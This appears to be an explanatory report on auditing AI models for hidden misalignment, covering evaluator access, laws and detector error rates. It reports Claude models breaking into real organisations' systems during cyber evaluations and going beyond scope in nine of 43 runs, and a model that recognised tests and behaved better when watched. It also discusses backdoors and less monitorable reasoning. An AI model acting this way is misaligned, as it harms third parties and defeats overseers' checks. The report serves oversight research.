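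Testing a model's outputs can show that it rarely misbehaves, but only on inputs like the ones tested. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of such inputs and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 3,000 clean answers an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. But if none of the tested inputs contains a backdoor's trigger, the tests will miss the backdoor even if it works every time it is triggered. Activations from the same inputs would probably not reveal it either, so the auditor would need the weights and preferably the base model too.

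### Internal evidence after real incidents

Developers have all six kinds of access to their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

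Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

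Explaining why the models acted as they did is harder. Claude's conduct is more worrying if it knew that the systems were real, and a transcript may not be enough to tell whether it did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put significant effort into them. However, the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested could not answer these questions about belief. If an internal reading suggested that Claude believed the target was fake, investigators could rerun the task with clear evidence that the target was real and see whether Claude stopped.

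Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the evaluation in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the task only ten times would have had about a 10% chance of missing this behaviour.

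In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues on four grounds that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and its assessment of their alignment. These grounds can fail together if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists as a limitation. Both the record of earlier models and the latest assessment could then look better than they should.

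According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. The estimate was "very low" in February and "low" in the report the article covers. Anthropic attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents, so it was based on observed behaviour.

### What outside reviewers could examine

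METR's access varied greatly between reviews in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to prompt the model and read its answers and reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. An evaluator with this kind of access can read what a model writes but cannot train a probe or steer the model.

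Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from a single document, the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

A reviewer who has only documents can still find serious faults in an argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that put the risk from automated research at "very low". It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about overall risk. METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of its own evaluations and other evidence that appeared later. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted version of that report, METR called some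 supporting claims weak and asked for deeper study of whether models recognise tests and whether their written reasoning hides what they are doing. A reviewer cannot investigate either question from documents alone, or discover that a probe fails on data the developer did not try.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, with a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

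Readers cannot fully check this judgement. METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained quite uncertain.

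Reviewers can also test a safeguard directly. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

### New terms for evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. They should understand how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

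*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team of independent evaluators at Anthropic has six members and that the company cannot veto their findings. This is a clear change from the terms Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. However, evaluators who are free to publish their findings may still be unable to publish the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment illustrates.

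An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for evaluators to work inside the company, follow models through training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but has said pooled or government funding would be better. METR, by contrast, evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

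Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to access or how they should report their findings. Two evaluators with "employee-like access" could therefore run quite different tests, depending on whether that access includes activations, weights and training data.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

While outsiders were gaining access, the two best-known industrial interpretability teams were narrowing their goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

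The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Auditors relying on outputs alone would have reached a false result, which steering along a single direction in the activations partly corrected. Anyone repeating this test should include random vectors of the same length as a control. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

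The team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was another reason. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the number of active features, but later concluded that they could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for an SAE's usefulness. They learned more from proxy tasks, such as the comparisons in which SAEs did worse than linear probes. They now recommend trying prompting, probing and steering before anything more complicated, an approach Nanda and colleagues call "method minimalism".

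Nanda and colleagues do not consider the older aim useless and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time. But Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One reader commented on the team's post that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can substantially reduce risk. The two readers disagree mainly about whether AI can be made safe enough without a deep theory of how it works.

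Anthropic's team, which had mainly tried to decompose models into understandable parts, made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey said in December 2026 that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that is not stated in a model's output and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only transcripts will miss more of it.

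In the CHIVE experiments, reading the conversation was enough to match every internal tool. If conversations become less informative, the same tools could start to add something simply because reading the conversation would work less well. That would strengthen the case for using the tools, but it would not make them more accurate. An auditor would still have to deal with their false and missing descriptions, and would have less text to check them against.

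### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the two laws that bear most directly on outside examination. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets evaluators send a model inputs and receive its outputs, so the Article clearly covers ordinary black-box testing. It does not mention weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include both. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

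The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It does not say that these methods must examine the models' internals. European law therefore gives a regulator a power it could use for white-box inspection, but does not require anyone to inspect a model this way.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. This requirement does not by itself guarantee white-box inspection, because an auditor can assess a company's safety practices from documents, interviews and tests of outputs, as METR did in much of its reviewing in 2026.

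### What a flag is worth

When an auditor does have access to activations, the usual result is a score from a detector, and a threshold above which the detector flags a case. The chance that a flagged case is really bad depends on how common bad cases are. If a fraction π of cases is bad, and the detector flags a fraction d of bad cases and a fraction f of good ones, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

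In this invented example, a detector catches 90% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones. The developer moves it to a new model, where it still catches 90% of bad cases but flags 5% of good ones. The table gives the results for 100,000 cases, of which 100 are bad.

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Good cases flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 1.8% |

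Reviewers read about 12 flagged cases for each bad one they find on the original model, and about 57 on the new model. The detector may still be useful on both models, because reading 5,085 cases is much less work than reading 100,000. But a flag alone is poor evidence that a particular answer was dishonest, and the detector misses ten of every 100 bad cases on either model.

Published detectors have error rates in this range. The probe in *Telling FIBS* caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 3% of honest statements, so if one statement in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of its flags would be right. A second detector can improve this greatly if it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, if a second detector with the same error rates as the first but independent errors reviewed the flags, 81 bad cases and about ten good ones would remain, so 89% of the flags would be right. Two probes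 trained on the same activations would probably share many of their errors, so adding the second would help much less.

Anthropic's search for incidents had the same structure on a larger scale. The first stage flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts. It looked for internet access rather than misbehaviour, so most of these flags were not mistakes, but such a search is practical only if a second stage can process millions of transcripts.

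### Testing a detector again on a new model

A small rise in a probe's scores can increase its false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. If the scores of good cases follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and one that flags 5% lies 1.64 above it. The scores therefore need to rise by only about 0.7 standard deviations, which could easily happen if the map between two models introduces a slight error in the average activation. AUROC would not reveal the problem if the scores of bad cases rose by the same amount, because it depends only on how cases rank against each other. A study can therefore report that a probe transfers almost perfectly even though its old threshold is no longer usable.

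An auditor can easily recalibrate the threshold without labels. Because nearly all ordinary cases are good, a threshold that flags 1% of the new model's ordinary traffic gives a false-alarm rate close to 1%. Measuring the detection rate is harder because it requires known bad cases from the new model. If the detector catches 18 of 20, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Auditors who lack natural examples have to use model organisms, with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

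Error rates measured on one model do not carry over to another, so an auditor has to revalidate a transferred tool on the new model, at the threshold that will be used there. Coverage can indicate that a transfer is likely to fail, but it does not measure either of the error rates the auditor needs. The auditor also has to revalidate the tool when a developer updates a model, because an old probe will usually still return plausible scores even if the update has changed what they mean.
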